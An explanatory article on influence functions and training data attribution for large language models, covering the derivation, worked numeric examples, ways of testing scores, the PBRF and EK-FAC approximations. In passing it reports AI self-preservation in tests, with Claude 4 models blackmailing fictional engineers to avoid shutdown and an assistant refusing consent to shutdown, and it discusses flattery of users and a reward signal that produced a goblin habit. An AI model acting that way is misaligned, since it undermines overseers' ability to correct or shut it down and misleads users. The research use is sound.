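# The reliability of influence functions for explaining and predicting the behavior of large models

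## What an influence function estimates and how the estimate can be tested

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would differ if one of its training examples had counted slightly more or less. Researchers apply them to large language models to investigate which training data produced an unwanted disposition, meaning a tendency that shows across many prompts, such as flattering the user. The data may run to hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for a developer to read.

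Training examples related to a behavior are sometimes easy to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, from GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models put goblins and gremlins into more and more of their metaphors. OpenAI's staff noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. They compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs that didn't, and found a reward signal that favored the creatures. They then searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the words.

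That worked because the habit came with a word to search for, but blackmail has no such word. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from tests in which Claude 4, a model family made by Anthropic, sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. They considered three explanations: the training meant to make the model helpful and harmless accidentally encouraged blackmail, the behavior was a bad generalization from some other part of training, or the safety training had gaps and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. After a series of experiments in which they changed the training data and measured the behavior again, they mostly favored the third explanation.

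Training data attribution methods score training examples by how much they contributed to a given behavior, which would shorten this kind of work if the scores were right. The query is the output whose origins one wants to find. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) included among its queries a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The calculation also needs a measurement, which is a differentiable number that represents the behavior, usually the log-probability or the loss of the query. For behaviors that are easier to recognize than to write down as a target text, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, sample several answers to a prompt, have a language model grade them for the behavior, and build the measurement from the answers'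 log-probabilities and grades. In both cases, the scores describe contributions to the measurement, which may not capture the disposition.

The leave-one-out effect would answer the developer's question most directly. It is how far the measurement moves when one example is deleted and the model is trained again. Computing it this way is impractical for a large model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 365 million short documents, about 160 billion tokens, so retraining once per document would take 365 million pretraining runs.

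### The formula

An influence function replaces the retraining with a derivative. Write L(z, θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on example z. Training on N examples looks for the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Now give one example z some extra weight ε and minimize again. The minimizer becomes a function of that weight:

θ*(ε) = argmin over θ of [ J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) ]

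Setting ε = −1/N deletes z, since it cancels the example's share of the average, and ε = +1/N adds another copy. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The left-hand term contributes H · dθ*/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at θ*. The other term contributes ∇L(z, θ*). Solving for the derivative gives

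dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The chain rule carries this over from the parameters to a measurement f:

I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying I(z) by ε gives the predicted change in f, so removing z should change f by about −I(z)/N.

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss on z, so giving z extra weight pushes the parameters the opposite way. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters, so a small push moves them a long way in directions that the other examples barely constrain. The gradient ∇f picks out the part of that movement that affects the measurement. All three terms come from the model the developer already has. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing ∇fᵀH⁻¹ once per query, then taking its dot product with each training example's gradient, saves a great deal of computation.

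*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) used the first derivative of an estimator to study how robust it is to small changes. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the idea to deep learning.

Papers use different sign conventions, which often causes confusion. Koh and Liang measure how extra weight on a training example changes the test loss, so helpful examples get negative scores. Others report the effect of removing the example, which flips the sign. From here on, positive influence means that more weight on the example raises the measurement. When the measurement is the log-probability of the query, an example with a high positive score is called a proponent of the query.

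The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum where the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction. Large neural networks generally violate these assumptions, but the estimate can be inaccurate even when every assumption holds.

### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model is a single parameter θ with loss ½(θ − z)² on each number z. The average loss has second derivative H = 1 and is lowest at the mean of the data, so θ* = 3. An influence function can estimate how θ* would change if the 6 were removed from the training data.

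The gradient of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the derivative of θ* with respect to the weight on the 6 is +3. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the predicted change in θ* is −0.75. The mean of the remaining points, 1, 2 and 3, is 2, so the true change is −1, and the estimate has the right sign but three quarters of the right size.

The influence function underestimates the change because it accounts for the 6 pulling θ upward but not for the curvature the 6 adds to the loss. Deleting the 6 removes both, and with less curvature θ moves further. The exact response is θ*(ε) − 3 = 3ε/(1 + ε), and the influence function keeps only the numerator. A Newton step also accounts for the lost curvature by dividing by what remains, which gives −0.75 / (1 − 1/4) = −1. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, base their attribution method on a formula of this type for logistic regression,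 with a denominator that corrects for the deleted example's own weight.

If the measurement is f = ½θ², its slope at θ = 3 is 3, so the predicted change is 3 × (−0.75) = −2.25. The actual change is −2.5, from 4.5 to 2. The error is 10%, compared with 25% for the estimate of θ itself, because two mistakes partly cancel. The formula understates how far θ moves, but it also treats f as a straight line, which overstates the drop in f, since f flattens as θ falls. With the correct move of −1 and the same straight line, the prediction would have been −3. A close match on one measurement is therefore weak evidence that the estimated parameter change is right.

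With a million numbers instead of four, the missing factor would be 1/(1 − 1/1,000,000), which is negligible. The error can be larger when a group is removed, and a developer who wants to know where a disposition came from will usually be asking about a group. Suppose we remove both the 3 and the 6. The 3 has zero influence because it equals the mean, so the summed prediction stays at −0.75, but the mean of the remaining 1 and 2 is 1.5, a change of −1.5. Summing the exact leave-one-out effects also fails, because removing the 3 alone changes nothing and removing the 6 alone changes θ by only −1. Koh and Liang warned at the outset that their estimates depend on the model not changing too much, and they left the effect of removing a whole subpopulation as an open question.

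### Ways of testing a score

Park and colleagues consider reading the top-ranked examples to see whether they look relevant a useful sanity check, but often subjective and unreliable. Koh and Liang found, for instance, that some of the training images that most helped one image network recognize a fish were pictures of dogs. An example can therefore matter even if it looks irrelevant, and presumably the reverse also happens.

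Counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again on changed data, is the more rigorous test. In the leave-one-out version, one example is deleted at a time and the actual change is compared with the predicted one. Koh and Liang (2017) did this for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, and the predictions closely matched the actual changes for the 500 examples with the largest predicted effects. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation over the top 100 examples was 0.86, but they continued training from the finished parameters instead of starting over, which keeps the new model near the old one and so favors a local estimate. Leave-one-out testing also requires one training run per example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) argue in *Under the Influence* that the leave-one-out effect is a doubtful target, because it is very sensitive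 to the randomness of training and can miss effects that only a group of examples has.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) of Park and colleagues tests many examples at once. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and trains a model on each. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of its examples. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual measurements, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means that the method ranked the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Park and colleagues say the test requires 100 to 500 trained models, and Quirke and colleagues used 400 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Training that many models is feasible for GPT-2, but pretraining that many frontier models is not.

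The LDS compares ranks, so it does not measure whether estimates are the right size. In the four-number example, influence scores would rank subsets of any given size perfectly and earn an LDS of 1, even though the estimate for removing the 6 is a quarter too small. Often only the order matters. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) similarly concludes that TRAK, which also treats the model as linear around its trained parameters, introduces substantial error by doing so but still distinguishes highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. However, the proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues had about twenty times more parameters than documents. The LDS also uses random subsets, so a method could score well on it and still mispredict the effect of deliberately removing one unusual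 cluster.

One can test deliberate removal directly, and it is closer to what a developer would do. The tester deletes the top-ranked group (or adds more of it), retrains, and looks at the behavior, which takes only a handful of runs. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text that included hazardous biology, scored the training tokens by differentiating through the whole training run, deleted the top 10% and trained again. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they deleted a random 10%. The comparison is needed because deleting a tenth of almost any dataset does some harm. A group test cannot show which members of the group caused the change, though, or whether the scores further down the list are accurate.

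When even a few retrainings would take too much compute, researchers can use the tail-patch test, which Chang and colleagues devised for pretraining. They train the finished model for a single step on one top-ranked example and record the change in the probability of the query's answer, then average over the top ten examples and all queries. This measures an actual effect on the model, but it is the effect of adding the example at the end of training, when the model has already seen everything else. That may differ from the effect of leaving the example out from the start. One training step is also nearly as local as the derivative being tested, so I(z) and the tail-patch result can agree and both be wrong about retraining.

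The remaining test checks whether the method can retrieve a known source. Sindlinger and colleagues split a corpus into sentences with some property, such as reflexive pronouns like "himself", and sentences without it. They train one model on the full corpus and another only on the sentences without the property, and keep the cases where only the full model prefers the correct form ("The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself"). They then test whether the attribution method ranks the removed sentences near the top. This takes two training runs per property, but without the retraining, the source would only be assumed. The usual measures are recall@10, the share of queries with a correct source among the top ten results, and mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the best correct result.

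A retrieval test that counts only passages stating a fact as correct can treat influential passages as errors. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a standard text-search formula based on shared words, was better than their gradient-based method at finding passages that state a fact, but their method was better at finding passages that raise the model's probability of stating it. Some of these influential passages merely reinforced the model's expectations about common names or types of relation.

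Every one of these tests needs a random baseline, as the biosecurity figures show, and a text-based baseline that takes little compute, such as BM25. Random selection is too easy to beat because relevant examples can be very rare. In one of the datasets that Chang and colleagues used, each fact had on average 2.5 correct sentences among 19.6 million. Text-based methods can work well, and OpenAI found its goblins with word counts. If a word search finds the same examples as the influence function, or if deleting the search's top results has as much effect, then the influence calculation has only added computation.

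### Three claims that need different evidence

Defenders of attribution scores may claim that the scores explain a past output, predict the effect of changing the data, or forecast, before training, how a model will tend to behave. Evidence for one of these claims supports the others less than one might hope.

Explaining a past output means saying which training examples caused the model to produce it. A known, verified source is good evidence for such an explanation. Leave-one-out effects can mislead, because if a thousand pages carry the same fact, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so every page scores near zero even though the model learned the fact from them. Successfully reducing a behavior also doesn't establish what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehavior partly by training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This shows that adding the stories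 helps, and it fits their view that the blackmail came from pretraining, but the stories might have helped wherever it came from.

Testing a prediction about a data change requires counterfactual retraining, in which the model is retrained with that same change to its data, with the influence scores fixed beforehand. This shows whether removing or rewriting the examples has the effect the scores imply, whether or not the behavior originally came from those examples. For a developer who has to fix the model, this may be more useful to know than where the behavior came from.

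Forecasting a behavior before training is a different and harder problem, because the formula needs the trained parameters θ* and a measurement f of the behavior. Before training, θ* does not exist, and often nobody has thought of the behavior. A forecaster has to use gradients from an earlier or smaller model and guess which dispositions to look for. Testing this approach requires a record of forecasts made before the training run and checked after it, including the datasets that were flagged but turned out to be harmless. The goblin case shows why such forecasts would be useful. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause of the habit, and it developed the habit too.

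## Why the estimate and retraining can differ in neural networks

The influence formula requires that the loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached it, that the loss curves upward in every direction, and that the change to the data is small. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the first three conditions, and whether it meets the fourth depends on how much data one removes. Neural networks can violate all four.

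A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well. The setting that training reaches depends on where it started, so retraining without z has no single result. The loss is also flat along directions that connect equally good settings, so H has zero eigenvalues and no inverse.

Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, because further training uses more compute and can cause overfitting. The derivation assumes the gradient is zero, which it isn't at such a stopping point. The loss may even curve downwards in some directions, where the formula gets the sign wrong and predicts that giving z more weight will move the parameters towards a higher loss on z. The derivation also assumes that the change to the training data is small. Deleting one document from a large corpus may meet this assumption,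 but deleting everything related to a disposition probably doesn't.

Researchers patch the formula in two ways. They replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in those outputs. They also add a damping constant λ, which makes the matrix invertible:

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

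Here θˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. Damping shrinks the predicted movement most in directions with low curvature, which the training data barely constrain. With λ = 1, the predicted movement shrinks by about 1% in a direction with curvature 100 and by about 99% in a direction with curvature 0.01.

### Five sources of disagreement

The patched formula always gives a number, but it's no longer obvious what the number estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked this out by starting from leave-one-out retraining and changing it step by step until it became the influence estimate. They found five sources of disagreement:

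- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the finished parameters without the example, as Koh and Liang did for their convolutional network. In a network with many minima, the two procedures can end in different places.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
- The non-convergence gap arises because further training changes an unfinished model even if nobody deletes anything.
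- Linearization error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
- Solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately, since the exact calculation is too expensive.

The four-number example from the previous section illustrates the non-convergence gap. Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 6 had stopped early, at θ = 2.5 instead of 3. Deleting the 6 and training to the end would take θ to 2, a change of −0.5. But training to the end with all four numbers would have taken θ from 2.5 to 3, so the −0.5 combines a change of +0.5 from longer training with a change of −1 from deleting the 6. Bae and colleagues consider the extra training a nuisance and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining to the extent that they exclude it.

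To measure the five components, Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full dataset, then repeated the training 20 times, deleting a different random example each time. They compared the networks' outputs after each step of the decomposition. For logistic regression, all five components were small. For the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were the largest, usually at least ten times the size of the linearization and solver errors. In a two-layer transformer language model, which they stopped training after 10 passes over the data because it overfitted, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

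### The quantity that influence functions approximate

Since the three large gaps come from answering a different question, Bae and colleagues wrote down the question that the patched formula does answer. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With positive ε meaning more weight on z, as before, it is

θˢ(ε) = argmin over θ of [ (1/N) Σ Dᵢ(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θˢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² ]

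where yᵢ(θ) is the network's output on training example i. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output has moved from the old one. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the output y, and yˢ is the old output, then

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

The last part subtracts the slope of the loss at the old output. This makes D zero when the output doesn't change and keeps it from being negative when the output does change, even if the change would have lowered the training loss. With the usual language-model loss, minimizing D is equivalent to training the model on its own old predictions. If the finished model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% after some passage, D keeps it near 70%, although further training on the passage might have raised it.

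The term ε L(z, θ) represents the change to the data. A positive ε tunes the model on z, while ε = −1/N raises its loss on z to approximate deleting it. The last term, the damping penalty, keeps the parameters themselves close to where they were. At ε = 0 the current parameters minimize the whole expression, even if training stopped early, and differentiating the minimizer with respect to ε at that point gives exactly the patched formula. The PBRF therefore describes the effect of tuning the trained model to learn or unlearn one example while changing as little else as possible.

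Influence estimates match the PBRF well. Across five networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the predicted change in test loss had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, falling to 0.52 for one, so a close match in size doesn't guarantee the right order.

Some of the disagreement depends on choices the developer controls. Bae and colleagues found that longer training shrank the non-convergence gap and that a stronger penalty on large weights shrank all five components. More damping (a larger λ) reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so raising λ can make an influence estimate agree better with the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from retraining.

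### What a local estimate leaves out

Training can change a network in ways that no small adjustment of the finished model would reproduce. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation) and large reorganizations of how a model represents its inputs. They checked their estimates for language models against the PBRF but did not test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

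Suppose a model learned early in training to infer what a user believes, and later came to use that ability for flattery. Training without the data that taught it this inference might have prevented the flattery. In the finished model, however, thousands of other documents may sustain the circuit behind the ability, so unlearning one of the original documents would barely weaken it. The influence score could therefore estimate the PBRF accurately without showing which data first produced the circuit.

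The formula also uses only the final parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that it can't account for when the model saw an example, or for the optimizer's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. Identical examples get the same score even if the model saw one near the start of training and the other near the end.

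### Randomness between training runs

Even retraining provides only a noisy measurement of a single example's effect, because two runs on the same data produce different models when the initial weights or the order of examples differ. Suppose some measurement varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting one example lowers its average by 0.001. The difference between one run with the example and one without it would be almost entirely noise. It would take about 80,000 runs with the example and another 80,000 without it for the difference in averages to equal two standard errors.

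Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy and that a low correlation with it need not count against an attribution method. This explanation is more favorable to attribution methods than that of Bae and colleagues, who attribute the mismatch to a difference in target. Averaging over enough retraining runs would distinguish the two explanations, because it would remove the noise but not a difference in target. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution well, though their experiments used small models and datasets.

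One proposal is to treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and predict how that distribution changes when the data change. An example's influence can then be defined as the change its removal causes in the average measurement or in the variance, or as the Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without it, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other. In a small regression problem, removing the example that most affected the distribution changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A different example had the largest effect on the average. The linear datamodeling score depends only on averages, so finding an example that mainly affects the variance would do little to raise a method's score.

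### Influence functions as a limit of training

The distributional approach also yields a new justification for influence functions, through unrolled differentiation, which computes the effect of an example by differentiating through the steps of training. Consider plain gradient descent with step size η, and add weight ε to example z throughout:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η [ ∇J(θₜ) + ε ∇L(z, θₜ) ]

Let rₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to ε, evaluated at ε = 0. Differentiating the update gives

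rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − η [ Hₜ rₜ + ∇L(z, θₜ) ]

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. If r settles down, the bracket must be zero, so r = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), which is the influence function. Nothing in this argument requires the loss to have only one minimum.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version for random batches and Hessians without an inverse, in which the derivative through training converges to the influence function plus a component along the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. The proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, fast enough convergence to a local minimum, and an example z whose gradient has no component along the flat directions. In a test on a concrete-strength dataset, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat-direction component barely affected the measurements.

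This weakens the objection that influence functions only make sense for convex losses. The objection about early stopping remains, because the result concerns the end of long training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that unrolled differentiation doesn't require convergence and can capture the effects of batch order. But it is still a first-order estimate around one training run, so even if the influence function provably agrees with it, both may differ from retraining after a large change to the data.

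### Why scores for single examples don't add up

Suppose two identical documents state a fact, and either one is enough to teach it. Each document then has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both has an effect of one, because the model no longer learns the fact. No pair of scores can be right for every removal, since two zeros would have to add up to one. If the model instead needs two different documents to work out the fact, the individual effects add up to too much. Removing either document has an effect of one, but so does removing both.

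A developer investigating a disposition is likely to run into the two-copy problem, because many documents may teach it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how a language model learns grammar, lists this kind of redundancy as a limitation.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that additivity fails even in linear regression. They use the leverage h of an example, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example determines the model's prediction for it. The true effect of removing one example is 1/(1 − h) times the influence estimate. In the four-number example, each number has a leverage of 1/4, which is why the estimate came out at three quarters of the true change. If the data contain c identical copies of an example, then

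(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

If two copies of an example each have a leverage h of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one, and this ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/2. At 0.4, the summed influence estimates would predict only a fifth of the true effect of removing both. Effects can also cancel, in which case removing the two examples with the largest individual effects can do less than removing one of them.

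The top k examples in a ranking may therefore not be the k examples whose joint removal would change the model most. Hu and colleagues prove that choosing the top k can fail even if every leave-one-out effect is exact. A better procedure is to remove the top example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again, and repeat. In their experiments on two tabular datasets and MNIST, this found groups with more influence than a single ranking did at every group size. It can still fail on clusters of duplicate examples because the first pick may already be wrong, and refitting after every removal is infeasible for a large language model.

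Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted effects of removing groups of training examples correlated well with the actual effects on a range of real datasets, even when the errors in the predicted size of the effect were large. Their theory shows that this correlation need not hold in general. Influence estimates may therefore rank groups usefully even when they get the sizes wrong, but how reliable the ranking is depends on the dataset.

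Selecting training data by influence score can also produce a worse model than selecting it at random. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports this result for small networks trained on 500 to 5,000 examples from two image datasets. Selecting by ordinary influence scores produced training sets with so many similar examples that some classes were missing.

### Replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance

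Bayesian influence functions avoid the missing inverse by considering many parameter settings near the finished model. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define a local posterior, a probability distribution that favors parameters with low training loss close to θˢ:

p(θ) ∝ exp( −Σ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² )

The constant γ controls how tightly the distribution stays around the finished model, much as damping does. The influence of z on a measurement f is then

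BIF(z, f) = −Cov( L(z, θ), f(θ) )

with the covariance taken over this distribution. Extra weight on z makes settings with a high loss on z less probable. If f tends to be high where the loss on z is low, the average of f rises, so z has positive influence.

In the four-number example with γ = 0, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/4. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 6 is (3 − 6)/4 = −0.75, so removing the 6 should change θ by −0.75, as the influence function predicts. In a network, the covariance and the influence function can give different predictions, because the covariance also reflects the shape of the loss some distance away from θˢ. Using the covariance does not solve the two-copy problem, because the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so a group's Bayesian score is still the sum of its members' scores.

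Computing the covariance requires a sampler that takes noisy gradient steps around the trained parameters. At each draw, the researcher runs the model on every training example and query and records the losses. This avoids inverting a matrix, but the compute grows with the number of draws times the number of examples. Scoring Chang and colleagues' 365 million documents with 2,000 draws would take several hundred times as much compute as one training pass over them, assuming a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass.

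The Bayesian method is faster when there are few examples to score. Kreer and colleagues compared it with EK-FAC, the approximation to the curvature matrix that Grosse and colleagues used, on language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster for the largest models, but this comparison did not test accuracy against retraining. In retraining tests on small images, the two methods were about equally accurate and EK-FAC was about five times faster. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian scores predicted the results of retraining less accurately than EK-FAC did. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to difficulties with sampling.

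Those difficulties matter because nobody yet knows how to choose the sampler's settings well. Some settings, including γ, are part of the definition of the posterior, so changing them changes the quantity being estimated as well as the accuracy of the estimate. However, the method is well defined at any point in training, so researchers can also use it to track how influence changes as a model develops.

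### Whether the PBRF is the right target

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can replace leave-one-out retraining as the standard for judging influence estimates. It is well defined for a partly trained network and takes less work to compute than retraining does. They also point out that many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't depend on predicting the exact result of retraining. For judging an approximation to the patched formula, the PBRF seems clearly the better standard, because a mismatch with it points to linearization or solver error.

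A developer who asks why a model flatters users wants to know whether it would still do so if it had never seen certain data. The PBRF answers a different question, because it starts from a model that already flatters users and penalizes changes to that model's outputs and parameters. It may still give the right answer if the behavior depends smoothly on the data and no single group of documents was needed to start it. The theory doesn't guarantee this, and showing that influence estimates agree with the PBRF can't establish it. The PBRF is closer to what is needed by a developer who plans to correct the finished model with a little further tuning. For claims about what the data did, it is at best a substitute for retraining, and it has to be tested against retraining for the kind of behavior in question.

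## Approximations that make the calculation possible in large language models

The patched formula needs the inverse of G + λI, a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion parameters, the matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. The formula also needs the gradient of every training text that might have mattered. Computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat the work for every query.

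### Solving for the inverse step by step

Nobody needs the whole inverse. It's enough to know its product with one vector v, the gradient of the measurement. Koh and Liang computed this product with an iterative solver called LiSSA, which repeats the update

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁

Here G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch of data and α is a step size. Software can multiply G̃ by a vector without storing the full matrix. With more steps, αrⱼ approaches (G + λI)⁻¹v, for the same reason that 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … approaches 1/a when a is between 0 and 2.

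LiSSA often needs thousands of steps because α has to be small enough to keep the update stable in the direction with the highest curvature, which slows progress in every other direction. Suppose the damped curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and α is 1/100. The first component is correct after one step, but the second has reached only about 10% of its correct value after 1,000 steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out that stopping early therefore acts like extra damping on the low-curvature directions. Each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and LiSSA has to start again for each query.

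### EK-FAC

EK-FAC replaces G with a matrix structured enough to be inverted directly. Optimization researchers developed the method to speed up training, and Grosse and colleagues adapted it to influence functions in language models.

With the usual language-model loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix G equals the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss on tokens sampled from the model's own predictions (using the real next tokens would give a different matrix). A developer can therefore estimate G by running the model on training text, sampling a next token at each position and backpropagating the resulting loss.

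EK-FAC then ignores all interactions between layers, so G becomes a set of separate blocks, one per weight matrix. The blocks are still very large. A GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.36 million weights, so its block has 5.6 trillion entries and would take up about 22 terabytes.

The next step uses the form of the gradient. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's input activations a, and the gradient s with respect to the layer's outputs. The block is the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ssᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC, the older version of the method, replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

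G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of ssᵀ

The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so two small inversions replace one enormous one. In the GPT-2 layer, A is 768 by 768 and S is 3,072 by 3,072, about 10 million numbers together. The arithmetic needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so the two inversions take roughly 450 million times less arithmetic than inverting the full block.

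Splitting the average is only valid if activations and output gradients are independent, and they generally aren't. Suppose that for one weight, the activation a and the output gradient s are both 2 on half the tokens and both 0 on the rest. The average of a²s² is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 2 × 2 = 4, so it underestimates the curvature by half. If a were 2 on one half of the tokens and s were 2 only on the other half, the true value would be 0, but K-FAC would still give 4.

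EK-FAC partly corrects this. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, which are the directions that K-FAC treats as independent, but measures the average squared gradient along each direction instead of multiplying two averages. In the one-weight example it would measure 8. The correction adds 2.36 million numbers for the GPT-2 layer, bringing the total to 12.4 million, or about 50 megabytes. EK-FAC doesn't change the directions, so it leaves out any remaining correlation between them.

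The correction matters more in language models because a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens. The average squared gradient of a 512-token text would be 512 times that of one token if the tokens' gradients were independent, and 512² times if they were identical. Real directions fall between these extremes, and Grosse and colleagues expect token gradients to be more correlated along directions that track a text's overall topic than along those that track grammar. They fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues using the summed gradients.

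Damping is now easy to apply, because adding λI to G just adds λ to every eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. After fitting EK-FAC to a model, they needed only a few matrix multiplications for each new query.

### Searching the training data

Once the inverse has been approximated, the training gradients take most of the compute. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing it. One was to filter the corpus with a variant of BM25, a word-matching formula in the TF-IDF family, and compute gradients only for the 10,000 texts that best matched the query's distinctive words. This biases the results, because the filter removes texts that influence the model without sharing the query's words, and those are often the most interesting ones.

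Grosse and colleagues also used query batching. A training text's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so they could compute it once, compare it with many queries and then discard it. This requires keeping all the query gradients in memory, so they compressed each layer's query gradient, after multiplying it by the inverse curvature, to a matrix of rank 32. In a layer the size of GPT-2's, this would reduce 2.36 million numbers to about 123,000. The compression barely changed the scores and let them process hundreds of queries in one pass over the data.

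Even so, they scanned only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. They had estimated that scanning about 5 million would usually be enough to find ten as influential as the top ten from the filtered search. The search therefore finds strong examples, but the unscanned part of the corpus may contain stronger ones.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" computes influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. It leaves out the attention layers, the embeddings and some smaller components, so a training example that changes what the model attends to could matter a great deal and still get a low score.

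The calculations also left out fine-tuning, which is a large omission for anyone investigating a model's dispositions. Many of the queries were answers from a fine-tuned assistant, but the calculations used smaller models that had only been pretrained. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as showing which texts made a response part of the model's initial repertoire, not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

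### Checking EK-FAC against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against LiSSA and a plain dot product of gradients, which is equivalent to replacing G with the identity matrix. They used each method to estimate the PBRF, the result of actually tuning the model on an example while keeping it close to its current state. They tested small networks for regression and image classification, then a language model with 810 million parameters on five queries, including the shutdown dialogue. In each case, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the estimated influences and the PBRF for 500 training examples, averaged over ten measurements.

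On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated more strongly with the PBRF than the dot product did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and it was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries, even including the time needed to fit it.

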